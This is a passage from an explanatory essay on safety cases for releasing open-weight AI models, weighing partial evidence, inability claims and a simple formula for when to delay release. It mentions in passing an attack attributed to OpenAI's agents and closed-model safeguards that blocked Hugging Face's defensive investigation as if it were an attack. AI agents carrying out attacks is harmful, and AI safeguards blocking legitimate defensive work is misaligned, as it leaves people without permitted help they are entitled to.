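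Finally, AI developers have far less experience than repository programmes, which have been refining their assessments for decades and can study ore deposits that are millions of years old. The gpt-oss assessment and DeepSeek's policy are only sixteen months apart. However, a developer can compare its predictions about misuse with what happened a year after release, whereas nobody alive will see whether a prediction about a repository in 100,000 years was right. Records of these comparisons would make later safety cases much better if developers published their predictions beforehand and someone tracked the misuse.

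### Whether partial measures can justify release

Supporters of open release argue that withholding a model also has drawbacks. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, it used open models because the safeguards on closed models had misclassified some of its work as an attack and blocked it. Demanding complete evidence would delay such benefits indefinitely, and regulators don't demand it of repositories.

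A claim of inability also avoids the hardest guesses. If even a well-funded attacker can't make the model do something dangerous, the developer doesn't need to know how many attackers there are. The UK's AI Security Institute and GovAI have published a sketch of a safety case that makes this claim about cyberattacks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for regulating AI, cites Buhl and others, who expect safety cases to rely on tests of whether a model can do dangerous things in the short term, and perhaps on mathematical models and proofs later.

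Critics reply that not finding a danger is weak evidence of safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare AI safety cases with practice in other industries in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, not merely because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. They object that one template for a cyber safety case supports a claim of no risk with evidence but no argument to connect the two. They also want developers to maintain a safety case for as long as the system is in use.

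The developer of an open-weight model can't fully meet this last demand. It can keep updating the document, but it can't make users install a corrected model. More of the case has to rest on decisions made before release, such as what to leave out of the training data. Those decisions need testing as well. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on its biology scores when they compared it with a similar model trained without that reduction.

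The remaining doubt is difficult to quantify. Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify it for a claim that a model can't help with cyberattacks. They found the numbers hard to justify, but the attempt helped improve the safety case. They also proposed using language models as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but similar models are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement would add little confidence.

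Even without reliable numbers, a simple comparison shows what the two sides disagree about. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous although every measure passed, and q the probability that waiting would reveal this. H is the harm that refusing release would then prevent, and B is the benefit lost by waiting, measured on the same scale. Waiting is better if:

**p × q × H > B**

With invented values of 5% for p and 50% for q, waiting is better if the harm prevented (H) is more than 40 times the benefit lost (B). For a modest model similar to several existing ones, H is small because attackers can use the existing models instead, so partial measures are probably enough. For a model that might help someone cause an epidemic, H could be thousands of times B, and even a small shared error is a reason to wait.

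Irreversible releases therefore need more evidence, but not all need the same amount. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as an open question whether some open-weight models should face stricter testing or get special exemptions. Exemptions are easiest to defend for models that add almost nothing to existing ones and stay far below a fixed limit. A model that outperforms all earlier open models in a dangerous field should face the stricter testing, because previous releases are the least useful guide to what people will do with it.
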